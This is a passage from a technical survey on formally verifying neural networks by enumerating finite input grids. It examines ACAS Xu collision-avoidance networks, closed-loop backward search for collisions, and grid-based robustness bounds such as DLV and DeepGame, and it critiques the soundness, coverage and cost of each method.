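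They trained two networks for the situation in φ9. The small one has five hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and chose the same advisory as the table in 96.87% of the states. The large one has seven hidden layers of 100 ReLUs and agreed in 98.54%. On a grid of 860,672 states, these rates leave about 27,000 disagreements for the small network and about 12,600 for the large one. Julian and Kochenderfer report 97.9% agreement for their three-input networks.

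The comparison tool was ReluVal, a verifier that propagates symbolic bounds through the network's layers and splits the input region when the bounds are too loose. ReluVal used several processor cores, while the enumeration used one.

| Method | What it checks | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | φ9 for f on all real inputs in P | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Enumeration for φ9 | f at 60 grid points | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
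| Enumeration of the whole grid | f at all 860,672 grid points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

For φ9 alone, enumeration was about 300 times faster than ReluVal on the small network and 86,000 times faster on the large one. Running the whole grid was only 1.6 times faster than ReluVal on the small network and about 200 times faster on the large one, but its results can settle every other specification too. The large network has almost six times as many parameters as the small one. ReluVal took 275 times as long on it, while running the whole grid took only 2.3 times as long.

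ReluVal proves a theorem about f and the enumeration proves one about f(q(x)), so these ratios do not compare two ways of proving the same theorem. ReluVal is also old, and a comparison with a newer verifier such as α,β-CROWN could give quite different ratios. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* includes a workflow that runs α,β-CROWN on the competition's version of the ACAS Xu problems.

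Jia and Rinard report how long the check of φ9 took but not whether φ9 was true. They state that φ9 requires "strong left", as in *Reluplex*, but describe the program as checking for "weak right" at all 60 states. A network that passed that check would violate φ9 at every state. This may be only a slip in the text, and it does not affect the time needed to run 60 states. The experiment is therefore still evidence about speed, but it does not establish that either network satisfies φ9.

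### Sixty states or ninety

By Jia and Rinard's definition, the program should check S_P, and counting the states in S_P one input at a time gives a number larger than 60.

| Input | Range in φ9 | Grid points in the range | Grid points that permitted inputs round to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2,000 to 7,000 | 5, inferred from the total | at least 5 |
| Angle to the intruder | −0.4 to −0.14 | −0.314 and −0.157 | −0.471, −0.314 and −0.157 |
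| Intruder's heading | −3.141592 to −3.131592 | −π, if rounding of the limit is ignored | −π |
| Own speed | 100 to 150 | 100 and 150 | 100 and 150 |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 150 | 50, 100 and 150 | 50, 100 and 150 |
| All combinations | | 60 | at least 90 |

The four inputs other than distance have 12 combinations of grid points within the range (2 × 1 × 2 × 3), so a total of 60 implies five distances. S_P also contains the angle −0.471, because the lowest permitted angles round to it, and this raises the number of combinations per distance to 18. Since 60 is not a multiple of 18, the experiment cannot have included that angle at every distance. With the same five distances, S_P has 90 states. It would have more only if 2,000 or 7,000 were not a grid point and rounded to a distance outside the range.

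The figure of 90 is a calculation from the published grid, and Jia and Rinard do not mention it. Checking the 30 missing states would add almost nothing to the running time. Without them, passing at the other 60 proves only that f(q(x)) satisfies φ9 for permitted angles from about −0.393 to −0.14. The 60 runs do not cover the rest of the permitted interval, which is just under 3% of it. A counterexample at −0.471 would go unnoticed, even though an aircraft could receive the wrong advisory at a measured angle of −0.395.

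The check of 60 states is correct for a slightly different specification, in which P applies to the rounded measurements instead of the real ones. An engineer would have to choose that specification knowingly, because the intruder's real position determines whether a turn is safe.

The intruder's speed is an example of saturation. Property φ9 permits speeds from 0 to 150, but the lowest grid value is 50, so the network receives a speed of 50 for a stationary intruder. That error is twice the usual limit of half a step, or 25. Saturation would be far worse for φ1, which covers own speeds of 1,145 or more. A quantiser that clamps to the table's range would turn all of these speeds into 200, so the proof would depend on the network's behaviour at a speed outside the property's range.

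Clamping also has to be part of the program. Jia and Rinard write that they implement all inputs except distance with the formula for uniform quantisation, which contains no clamping. With a step and an offset of 50, the formula turns a speed of 0 into

50 · round((0 − 50)/50) + 50 = 0

and 0 is not one of the four speeds in the grid. If the program followed the formula literally, φ9 would involve four intruder speeds and 120 states, and even a run over all 860,672 states would miss some of the inputs that f could receive. Their actual program may well clamp, but a proof by enumeration depends on details like this, and a reader cannot check them from the formula.

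### Exactness on the deployed program

Jia and Rinard describe their results as exact and free of floating-point error, because enumeration runs the real arithmetic instead of modelling it. This is correct if the check covers S_P and runs the deployed program on the deployed processor, or on an exact simulation of it.

Their experiment did not meet these conditions because it ran the networks in PyTorch on a workstation, in large batches, while an aircraft would run its own software on one measurement at a time. Software can add the same numbers in a different order in the two settings, which may change the last digits of a score and, where two advisories are nearly tied, the decision. A certification run would have to use the aircraft's own code. As Jia and Rinard point out, the program must also be deterministic, because otherwise a later run on the same grid point could give a different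 result.

The quantiser is also part of the deployed program. For distance, Jia and Rinard avoid searching through the 32 grid values by rounding the measurement to a multiple of 5 and looking up the grid point nearest to that multiple. Close to a cell boundary, the result can differ from true nearest-neighbour rounding. For example, if two neighbouring grid distances were 1,000 and 1,010, a measurement of 1,003 would become 1,005, which is equally near to both, and the lookup could return 1,010 although 1,000 is closer. A run over the whole grid covers either result, but a run restricted to S_P is safe only if whoever runs it works out S_P from the quantiser as programmed.

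The method's most solid advantage is that it works with any network architecture. Enumeration only requires running f on inputs and checking the outputs, so the same few lines of code work for ReLU networks, for other activation functions, and for the continuous-depth models that Jia and Rinard mention, whose output comes from solving a differential equation. Developers of other verifiers need new mathematics for each new type of layer. However, enumeration makes no use of the structure of f. Passing at one grid point provides no information about the next, so certifying a region requires running f at every grid point in it.

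A proof about the network's best advisory may also not hold for the advisory the aircraft receives. ACAS Xu allows for sensor error by calculating several possible states around the measurement, giving each a weight, and choosing the advisory with the highest weighted average score. If "strong left" scores highest in every state and no weight is negative, it also has the highest average, so φ9 carries over as long as all the states satisfy P. A property of the form "never clear of conflict" may not carry over. Suppose clear of conflict scores 0.9 in two equally likely states, a left turn scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and a right turn scores 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Clear of conflict is not the best advisory in either state, but it has the highest average, 0.9 compared with 0.5 for each turn. This limitation applies equally to proofs about f and proofs about f(q(x)).

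### What rounding does to the advice

Jia and Rinard did not simulate any flights with their input-quantised networks. They argue that the accuracy is acceptable because earlier simulations showed that the lookup table gives effective advice when it uses the nearest entry. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because f(q(x)) returns the network's approximation of the nearest entry, not the entry itself. The network and the table choose different advisories in 1.5% to 3% of the table's states, counting every state equally however often it occurs in flight.

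The simulations by Julian and colleagues also provide some evidence against rounding. Across more than 1.5 million encounters, the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.546 in 10,000 with the table and 1.272 in 10,000 with the network on unrounded inputs, about 18% lower. The network also gave fewer alerts. Julian and colleagues suggest that its ability to use continuous states may explain the improvement. In one plotted encounter, the network advised a left turn slightly earlier than the table did, and the aircraft passed safely in front of the intruder instead of nearly colliding with it.

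If that explanation is right, the rounding layer removes some of the benefit of replacing the table with a network. The loss is hard to estimate from these figures because the network also differed from the table at the grid points, and the simulated encounters concentrated on near misses. Simulating f with and without the layer on the same encounters would measure the loss directly.

The grid is coarse. Rounding can change the angle by half a step, about 0.079 radians or 4.5°, which at 7,000 feet shifts the intruder's apparent position sideways by about 550 feet. HorizontalCAS counts a horizontal separation below 500 feet as a near collision if vertical separation is also lost. Rounding can therefore make an intruder on a collision course appear to pass at a safe distance, or the reverse. The nearest-entry table makes errors of the same size, and its simulation results suggest that later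 advisories correct many of them as the aircraft get closer.

A finer grid would reduce these errors, and Jia and Rinard note that it might improve accuracy by letting the network interpolate. The large network processed about a million states per second on one core. At that rate, a grid ten times finer in each of the five inputs, with about 100,000 times as many states, would still take only about a day. All 120 million states of the original ACAS Xu table would take two minutes, and the table before its reduction would take about six hours.

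Proving a property for every unrounded input takes far more computation. To find out which advisories their original networks could give, Julian and Kochenderfer divided the space of three inputs into 74.1 million cells and ran ReluVal on every combination of cell, network and advisory. The 14.8 billion queries for 40 networks took 227 processor hours. The table's grid for the same three inputs has 53,792 states per network, or about two million for all 40, which a single core could evaluate in a few seconds. But the cells cover every real input, so the results hold without a rounding layer.

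### The limit on the number of inputs

With k values for each of n inputs, the grid has kⁿ points. The grid for five inputs is manageable because two of them have only four values each, and because ACAS Xu handles the previous advisory and the time to loss of vertical separation by switching between networks. Jia and Rinard trained a network for only one of the 35 combinations of these two variables in their table. Running all 35 networks would require about 30 million evaluations, which would still take only half a minute.

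More intruders would soon exhaust this advantage. Suppose a single network took the measurements of all intruders at once. Each further intruder would add a distance, an angle, a heading and a speed, and so multiply the number of states by

32 × 41 × 41 × 4 = 215,168.

At a million states per second, checking every rounded input would take about two days for a network that handles two intruders and about 1,300 years for one that handles three. ACAS X avoids such networks by using the scores for individual intruders to choose a combined advisory. Even a small image of 784 pixels, each either black or white, has about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, which is too many to check on any processor.

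Jia and Rinard suggest rounding strongly correlated inputs together, which can shrink the grid by leaving out combinations that cannot occur. This requires a reliable argument that the omitted combinations cannot occur, because the proof does not cover them.

Verifiers that analyse the layers take time that grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs in the worst case, whereas enumeration only has to run the network once on each rounded input. Enumeration therefore suits large networks with a few coarse inputs. Many controllers have this form, but their users usually need more than a single correct advisory. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends Jia and Rinard's idea to whole encounters, in which each advisory changes the next state that the network receives.

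## The same aircraft problem over time: rounding the state of a control loop

ACAS Xu gives new advice every second, and each turn changes the distance and angles that the network receives a second later. A property such as φ9 concerns only one run of the network. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that such properties cannot show that a system is safe, because they leave out how the aircraft move.

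Julian and Kochenderfer found an example in VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The intruder is slightly above and the system advises a descent, but the pilot keeps climbing on earlier advice for three seconds before reacting. The aircraft rises past the intruder, and the system may then advise a climb. Each advisory makes sense for the aircraft's position at the time, but repeated reversals can end in a collision. The ACAS Xu benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe for the 2026 competition still consists of 186 problems, each about a single run of a network.

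In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran instead verify the closed loop, in which the network steers the aircraft and the aircraft's motion determines the network's next input. An encounter begins with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, and is unsafe if they later come within 500 feet horizontally while the time to loss of vertical separation is zero. The ownship, the aircraft that carries the system, flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder flies at up to 1,200.

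### Rounding the state instead of the network's inputs

Jia and Rinard round the distance and angles that enter the network. Bak and Tran round the physical state (the aircraft's relative position in x and y, the ownship's heading and both speeds) and then convert the rounded state into the network's five inputs.

With these coordinates, motion is easy to calculate. While the ownship turns at a constant rate c, its position (x, y) and velocity (v_x, v_y) satisfy

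x′ = v_x, y′ = v_y, v_x′ = −c·v_y, v_y′ = c·v_x

where the dash means the rate of change. These equations are linear, so multiplying by a fixed matrix gives the state one second later, and multiplying by its inverse gives the state one second earlier. A set of states with flat faces (a polytope) keeps its flat faces, and a program can compute the new set without approximation. In terms of distance and angle, the same motion would bend the faces. Julian and Kochenderfer trained their horizontal networks on x and y because polar coordinates made their bounds too loose.

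The quantiser rounds each position coordinate down to a multiple of the step size, then adds half a step. With a step of 500 feet, the error is at most 250 feet in each coordinate, or 354 feet in straight-line distance. This error can shift the intruder's apparent direction by about 0.3° when the intruder is 60,760 feet away, and by up to 20° when it is 1,000 feet away. Jia and Rinard's rounding of the angle can shift it by 4.5° at any distance.

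Only the network receives the rounded state. The aircraft continues from its true position, so position errors do not add up from one second to the next. If a simulation rounded the aircraft's actual position every second, an aircraft flying at 100 feet per second would never leave a 500-foot cell, because the rounding would return it to the middle each time.

The original loop and the quantised loop follow exactly the same path as long as the network gives the same advisory for the rounded state as for the true one. Once the advisories differ, a small rounding error can have a large effect. One second of a strong turn changes the heading by 3°. If one aircraft makes this turn and another does not, and both then fly straight at 1,000 feet per second, they drift apart by about 52 feet every second, or 500 feet in about ten seconds. Later advisories may correct the difference or increase it.

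The original system already rounds one quantity, the time to loss of vertical separation, because it has networks for only nine values of it. In one published trace, the system switches from the 50-second network to the 20-second network when the actual time falls from 36 to 35 seconds.

### Searching backwards from a collision

The program starts from the collision states and works out how the aircraft could have reached them. Because only relative position and heading matter, it places the intruder at the origin at the moment of collision, flying due east. It then divides the collision states into partitions, each covering a small range of positions, headings and speeds. Each partition fixes the last advisory and whether the time to loss of vertical separation stays at zero or counts down.

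For each partition, the program repeats these steps:

1. It multiplies the set by the inverse matrix for the last advisory. The result contains every state from which that advisory leads into the set one second later.
2. It lists the cells of the quantiser that overlap this earlier set.
3. For each of the five advisories that could have come before, it runs the corresponding network once per cell, on the cell's rounded state.
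4. It discards the cells where the network returns a different advisory, since the quantised loop would not have made that turn there.
5. If a remaining cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, it reports an unsafe encounter. Otherwise it goes back another second from the states that remain.

If no states remain, the partition is safe. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) explains that most methods search forwards because calculating backwards through a network is particularly hard. Here only the aircraft's motion runs backwards, and the network runs forwards on one point per cell.

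A simplified example shows how the program splits a set. Suppose the position step is 500 feet and both aircraft fly east at the same altitude, the ownship at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 950. In one partition, the intruder is 0 to 500 feet ahead of the ownship, and the last advisory was clear of conflict. One second earlier, the intruder was 750 feet further back, so it was 250 to 750 feet behind the ownship. This range overlaps two cells, one 0 to 500 feet behind and the other 500 to 1,000.

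The program runs the network for an intruder 750 feet behind and one 250 feet behind. Suppose the network returns clear of conflict for 750 feet and strong left for 250. The program discards the positions in the nearer cell and keeps those from 750 to 500 feet behind. Another second earlier, these positions were 1,500 to 1,250 feet behind, within a single cell, so one network run covers them all. If the network keeps returning clear of conflict, the search reaches the starting distance after about 80 steps and reports an unsafe encounter.

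### Soundness for the quantised loop

In their first theorem, Bak and Tran prove that the quantised loop is safe if the search returns "safe" for every partition. They suppose that an unsafe encounter exists and follow it backwards. Its last state belongs to some partition. Each earlier state belongs to the computed predecessor set, and its cell passes the network check because the quantised loop gave that advisory. The search therefore follows the encounter back to its start and reports it.

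The last step needs a small correction, because the program can miss a start in a cell that straddles the 60,760-foot limit. It reports a start only if the whole cell lies beyond that limit. The theorem holds if encounters begin slightly further out, and the extra distance needed is at most the diagonal of a cell, which is 707 feet for a 500-foot step.

The search can also report an encounter that does not exist even in the quantised loop. A range of speeds and headings has curved edges, so Bak and Tran enclose it in a five-sided polygon. With a heading step of 1.5°, the polygon contains speeds up to 0.01% outside the range, but it cannot hide a collision because it covers the whole range.

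### Does halving the steps always find a real collision?

When the search reports an unsafe encounter, the program picks a point well inside the set of possible starts and simulates the original system from there, without rounding. If the aircraft collide, the original system is unsafe. Otherwise, the program halves the rounding step for position, speed or heading and searches again. According to the second theorem, this process either proves some quantised loop safe or finds a collision in the original system.

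Bak and Tran call this completeness, but it is weaker than completeness in the usual sense, because the process never proves the original system safe. The process may also stop at a coarse quantised loop that is safe even though the original system is not.

Bak and Tran's proof assumes that the original system is "robustly unsafe", meaning that there is a small ball of starting states that all receive the same sequence of advisories and all end in a collision. Each advisory moves the states by an invertible matrix, so the ball ends up as an ellipsoid of collision states with positive volume. After enough halving, some partition fits inside the ellipsoid. They conclude that every start found from this partition lies in the ball, so simulating it must produce a collision.

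This does not follow from the assumption alone. The ball depends on the advisories at the true states, but the search uses the advisories at the rounded states, and the two can differ near a decision boundary. Suppose that, with everything else fixed, the network advises a left turn for headings above 10° and a right turn below. A cell from 9° to 10.5° has its centre at 9.75°, so at 10.2° the quantised loop turns right while the original turns left. Halving the cell corrects the advice at 10.2°, but the cell from 9.75° to 10.5° has its centre at 10.125°, so the advice at 9.9° becomes wrong. Smaller cells narrow the band of headings where the two loops disagree, but need not eliminate it.

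Choosing a smaller ball usually repairs this part of the proof. If the winning advisory has a positive margin at every step of every path from the ball, and the paths avoid the direction where the angle input jumps from 180° to −180°, then rounding with small enough cells does not change the advisories. This is the earlier condition that the margin must exceed the largest change rounding can cause.

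There is a second gap. Different sequences of advisories can lead to the same collision states, and near a decision boundary some of these sequences may exist only in the quantised loop, however small the cells are. A program that simulates one start per partition could keep choosing starts from these false sequences, so it would have to try a start from every sequence that the search finds. With both changes, the argument appears to work for robustly unsafe systems.

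For other unsafe systems, Bak and Tran rely on computers using finitely many numbers, so that repeated halving eventually reaches machine precision. This is of little practical use, since halving all three steps once multiplies the number of partitions by about 32. They suggest refining only the regions that the previous search found unsafe. The collisions they report do not depend on the theorem, because a simulation confirmed each one.

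### Collisions found and speeds proved safe

Bak and Tran ran the search on a server with 128 virtual processors. In the table, "no result" means they neither proved the original system safe nor reported a collision in it.

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Steps for position, speed and heading | Partitions | Quantised loop | Original loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 | 500 ft, 100 ft/s, 1.5° | 1,267,200 | unsafe | collisions, usually within a minute |
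| 1,000 to 1,200 | 250 ft, 50 ft/s, 1.5° | 3.7 million | safe, after 32 minutes | no result |
| 950 to 1,000 | refined until a simulation confirmed a collision | not given | unsafe | collision at 964.1 ft/s |
| 200, with the intruder at 185 | 250 ft, speeds fixed, 1.5° | 38,400 | safe, after 60.6 seconds | no result |

The first number of partitions is the product of 4 position cells, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 of heading, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for vertical separation.

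In one collision, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow, and the distance between them falls to 309 feet. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this problem.

Another case is more worrying, because the network's advice causes the collision. The ownship, flying at 114 feet per second, is already moving away from the path of an intruder approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second. Based on the published starting values, the two would pass about 4,300 feet apart if both flew straight. The network advises a long right turn that brings the ownship back into the intruder's path, and the distance falls to 254 feet.

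The collision at 964.1 feet per second is much more marginal, because the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when they lose vertical separation, only 1.5 feet inside the limit. It is a counterexample under the stated definition, but a slightly different speed or turn rate might avoid the collision.

A fourth collision involves an intruder flying slowly, at 390 feet per second. After a long left turn, the network switches to strong right just as the intruder's angle passes from −180° to 180°, although its actual direction has barely changed. Bak and Tran think this jump in the input probably causes the collision. Rounding to a finer grid would not remove the jump.

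### How the search compares with simulation and with bounding the network

Bak and Tran also simulated 150 million random encounters at equal altitude and another 150 million in which the time to loss of vertical separation counted down. At equal altitude, about 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a collision. With the countdown, the average was 0.07 per 1.5 million, because a collision also requires the random starting state to have the right timing.

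Most of these collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. The paper's text reverses the two, but its averages show this pattern. At equal altitude, no simulated collision had an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882. With the countdown, the highest ownship speeds were 343 in simulation and 964 in the search.

The simulations drew speeds and angles uniformly from the system's whole operating range, so their collision rates do not estimate the risk in real traffic. Uniform sampling is also a weak way to find rare failures, and simulations that favoured near misses would have been a harder test for the backward search.

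Julian and Kochenderfer's earlier method searches forwards. If ReluVal finds that an advisory is possible somewhere in a cell, the method assumes that the advisory could apply anywhere in that cell. It then continues from every cell the aircraft could reach. The method expands the reachable states to whole cells again each second, so the approximation error can build up over an encounter.

The resulting proof applies to the original network, but an "unsafe" result may be spurious. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that their HorizontalCAS networks keep the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart if the intruder flies straight and the turn rates are exact. The proof failed for these networks when the turn rates could vary slightly, but a retrained set that gives alerts more often passed with deviations of up to 0.2° per second. The method also failed to prove safety when both aircraft had the same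 speed, because the approximation allowed the intruder to come closer than it really could.

The last row of the table uses the same fixed speeds as HorizontalCAS but the larger ACAS Xu networks. Its 60.6 seconds of elapsed time can't be compared directly with the earlier method's 227 processor hours, but if the search kept all 128 virtual processors busy, it used about 2.2 processor hours, roughly a hundredth as much. Much of this reduction comes from proving less, since running the network once per cell does not establish what the original network advises elsewhere in that cell.

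### Why a collision carries over and a safety proof does not

One collision is enough to show that the original system is unsafe. The rounded search is used only to find candidate starting points for the simulation. The simulation confirms the collision using the original network on unrounded states, so even a badly chosen quantiser cannot invalidate the result.

A safety proof has to cover every state. Suppose the original network gives a dangerous advisory only for headings between 10.0° and 10.4°, and the quantiser replaces all headings from 9° to 10.5° with 9.75°. The quantised loop never gives that advisory, so the search can correctly prove that loop safe while the original system is dangerous. Teuber and colleagues therefore object that quantisation means analysing "only a surrogate system". The objection is fair for the proof covering 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second if the aircraft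 flies without the rounding layer, but it does not affect the collisions.

To get a proof that holds for the aircraft itself, an engineer has to either install the quantiser or bound the original network's outputs over every cell, as Julian and Kochenderfer did.

Both the proofs and the collisions depend on a simplified model of flight. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the ownship keeps its speed and makes every advised turn immediately and exactly, and the sensors have no error. "Clear of conflict" is modelled as flying straight, although a real pilot could then turn freely. These conditions mostly favour the system, so it is worrying that collisions still occur. They also seriously restrict the proofs, which do not cover a late pilot or a turning intruder.

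The search also checks for collisions only once per second. In that second, two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cover twice the width of the 1,000-foot collision circle, so the proof does not rule out a collision between checks. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the initial set.

### Later closed-loop results

*Closed Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023) turned the problem into a benchmark with several sets of assumptions and tested its properties on randomly generated cases. The benchmark gives other tools a common problem, but testing random cases does not prove that the properties hold over the whole operating range.

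Teuber and colleagues obtained a stronger kind of proof for vertical advice, without rounding the inputs. They started from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. A team including Mitsch and Platzer had already proved that following this envelope avoids collisions indefinitely. Teuber and colleagues then verified that the network always chooses a permitted action. The verifier checks only single runs of the network, but the earlier proof covers the aircraft's motion.

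They tested eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than clear of conflict, against intruders in level flight. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, each in under half an hour. The other six failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network reverses a climb into a descent and a near collision follows six seconds later. The two positive results exclude clear-of-conflict advisories, and a partial check with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples for both networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the open-source vertical and horizontal systems as proofs of concept, so neither the proofs nor the failures transfer directly to certified equipment.

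Other researchers are still working on proofs for unrounded controllers. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) divides a two-variable state space into 16,384 cells and searches them forwards and backwards. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, compute two kinds of backward set. The overapproximation contains every state that can reach a collision, so any starting state outside it is safe. The underapproximation contains only states that do reach one, so it can provide counterexamples. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, report faster verification but still consider scalability the main obstacle for realistic networks and nonlinear motion.

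Building the quantiser into the controller from the start avoids the problem of a surrogate. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) studies such controllers, which are made mainly of small Boolean lookup tables and have finitely many input cells and possible actions. It cites evidence that even coarse rounding of the inputs often reduces performance only slightly on standard control tasks, and notes that having finitely many input cells makes closed-loop verification much more scalable.

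## Searching a grid of images and extending the result to the inputs between

A verifier can also use a grid without changing the network. It runs the original network f on a finite grid of images, then proves that the result holds for every real-valued image in between. The second step is necessary because f can receive unrounded images. Jia and Rinard's method does not need this step, because f receives only grid points and running it on them completes the proof.

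### Nine points that missed a class change

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) developed an early method of this kind in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* and implemented it in a program called DLV. The user chooses an image, a region around it where the class should stay the same, and a set of small changes called manipulations. DLV applies the manipulations repeatedly to step through the region and checks the class after each step.

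If the class never changes, the image is safe with respect to the manipulations. To conclude that f is safe on every real input in the region, Huang and colleagues assume that each manipulation is "minimal", meaning that no smaller step within it leads to a class different from those at both of its ends. They concede that computing minimal manipulations is impractical, and justify using a grid by pointing out that pixels in image files have discrete values.

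An example in the DLV paper shows how a grid search can miss a change of class. A small network with two inputs decides whether a point lies above or below a curve, with over 99% accuracy. DLV starts at (3.59, 1.11) and takes steps of 1 in each direction, which gives nine points. The network assigns all nine to the same class, although part of the region belongs to the other class. DLV finds the change only after it moves to the first hidden layer and searches there in steps that correspond to smaller changes in the input.

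For image classifiers, DLV can search only a small part of the region. In a network for MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, it changed at most 150 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. Even 40 values that can each go up, go down or stay the same have about 10¹⁹ combinations. DLV therefore divides the values into groups and searches each group separately, assuming that the groups are independent. Its "safe" results depend on this assumption and on which values it changes.

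The misclassified images DLV finds do not depend on either. In one case, DLV took about 20 minutes to alter an image of a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30. The altered image was at a Euclidean distance of 0.19 from the original.

### The maximum safe radius and its finite version

Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, replaced the assumption of minimal steps with a Lipschitz constant. They scaled each pixel to a value between 0 and 1 and looked for the maximum safe radius of an image x, the distance from x to the nearest image that f classifies differently. They searched only images within a chosen distance d of x. If f gave all of them the same class as x, they treated the radius as slightly more than d.

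The finite maximum safe radius (FMSR) is the same minimum as the true maximum safe radius (MSR), but taken over grid images only. A grid image differs from x by a whole multiple of τ in every pixel, so τ is the step of a uniform grid centred on x.

Because every grid image is also a real-valued image, MSR ≤ FMSR. For the other direction, let x′ be the nearest misclassified image, at distance MSR from x, and let g be the grid point whose cell contains x′. With n pixels, the Euclidean distance from g to x′ is at most half the diagonal of a cell:

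h = τ√n/2

If f misclassifies g as well, then FMSR ≤ ‖g − x‖ ≤ MSR + h, and therefore

FMSR − h ≤ MSR ≤ FMSR.

This agrees with the error bound in Wu and colleagues' first theorem. For two pixels and τ = 0.1, h is about 0.071. If the nearest misclassified grid image is 0.3 from x, the nearest misclassified real-valued image is between 0.229 and 0.3 from x.

The argument fails if f classifies g correctly while x′ lies in its cell. To exclude this, Wu and colleagues require a margin m(g) large enough for the decision at g to extend to its whole cell. With K as the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the two competing scores, the condition is

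m(g) ≥ K·h, or equivalently τ ≤ 2m(g)/(K√n).

### A condition that excludes misclassified grid images

The theorem requires this inequality at every grid image within distance d of x, which already rules out any misclassified grid image in that region. Suppose there were one. A path of single grid steps would lead from it back to x without leaving the region, and somewhere along that path two neighbouring grid images would have different classes. The point halfway between them is τ/2 from each. With two or more pixels, τ/2 is less than h, so the inequality would require both classes to win at that point, which is impossible.

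If the condition holds everywhere, then f gives every grid image in the region the same class as x, and FMSR takes its default value just above d. The theorem then proves that f is safe for all images within d − h of x, including unrounded ones, but it does not locate the nearest misclassified image. The same argument applies to the Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes in all pixels. In the maximum norm, the condition allows only an exact tie at the halfway point.

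Wu and colleagues do not discuss this restriction. A verifier can avoid it by checking a smaller region. If every grid image within distance r has the same class as x and a margin of at least K·h, then f is safe within r − h. Any misclassified image the verifier finds further out gives an upper bound on MSR, with no condition on the margin. However, the two bounds can then differ by much more than h. If the margin shrinks towards a class boundary at only a tenth of the rate that K allows, it is below K·h at every grid image within 10h of the boundary.

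### Upper and lower bounds from a game

Wu and colleagues organise the search as a two-player game. A separate program first divides the pixels into groups, called features. Player I picks a feature, and Player II adds or subtracts τ at one pixel in it. The game ends when f misclassifies the image or the image is more than d away from x. To calculate the maximum safe radius, both players try to minimise the distance to a misclassified image.

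The program DeepGame computes the upper bound with Monte Carlo tree search. It balances promising moves against moves it has rarely tried, completes each game with random moves, and stores the closest misclassified image it has found. The distance from x to that image is an upper bound on MSR, whatever the Lipschitz constant is. Playing more games can lower this bound but cannot raise it.

For the lower bound, DeepGame uses A*, a search algorithm that always continues from the image with the smallest estimated total distance. The estimate for a grid image g is its distance from x plus m(g)/K, the distance within which the Lipschitz constant rules out a change of class. Once DeepGame has checked all images within a certain number of steps of x and found none misclassified, it takes the distance at that depth as a lower bound on FMSR.

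Both parts of this procedure work better with the Manhattan distance than with the Euclidean distance. Wu and colleagues treat all images at the same depth as equally far from x, but two steps at one pixel give a Euclidean distance of 2τ, while two steps at different pixels give about 1.41τ. After a complete search to depth t, a valid Euclidean lower bound on FMSR is √(t + 1)·τ.

The estimate can also be too large. Suppose g differs from x by 0.1 at one pixel and m(g)/K is 0.1, so that the estimate is 0.2. A misclassified image could differ from g by 0.1 at another pixel, and it would then be only 0.141 from x.

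A second version of the game measures how well limiting an attack to certain features contains it. Player I now tries to maximise the distance, and DeepGame calculates the lower bound with alpha-beta pruning, a standard method for two-player games that skips moves which cannot affect the result.

### The cost of a fine enough grid

Suppose each class score has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of L and the margin is at least 0.5 at every grid image. Then K = 2L and the largest permitted step is 0.5/(L√n). The table shows the minimum number of grid images needed to cover the range from 0 to 1 at every pixel.

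| Pixels | Largest τ for L = 1 | Grid images for L = 1 | Largest τ for L = 10 | Grid images for L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.354 | 9 | 0.0354 | 841 |
| 10 | 0.158 | about 282 million | 0.0158 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 784 | 0.0179 | about 4 × 10¹³⁷⁰ | 0.00179 | about 4 × 10²¹⁵⁴ |

At a million runs per second, a search over ten pixels takes less than five minutes when L = 1 but about 37,000 years when L = 10. For 784 pixels, limiting the changes to 0.1 in either direction still leaves at least 12 values per pixel when L = 1, or about 10⁸⁴⁶ images, which is too many to search.

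The margin of 0.5 is also optimistic. The smallest margin in the region determines τ, and margins approach zero near a class boundary.

For L = 10 and 784 pixels, the grid needs 560 values per pixel. An ordinary 8-bit image file allows only 256, so the verifier would be checking more images than the format can represent.

A better arrangement of the points would not solve the problem. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, a single run at x proves that f is safe within m/K = 0.25 of x. Suppose that every further run also covers a ball of radius 0.25. Extending the proof to a radius of 0.5 then takes at least 2ⁿ runs in n dimensions, wherever the points are placed, because the larger ball has 2ⁿ times the volume of each small one. For 784 pixels, that is about 10²³⁶ runs.

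Wu and colleagues prove that their game's running time is polynomial in d/τ but exponential in the number of input dimensions. They estimate that the game tree has roughly 1000²⁰ nodes for small images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for ImageNet competition images. The features help guide the search, but a complete lower bound still has to account for all combinations of pixels.

### What the experiments found

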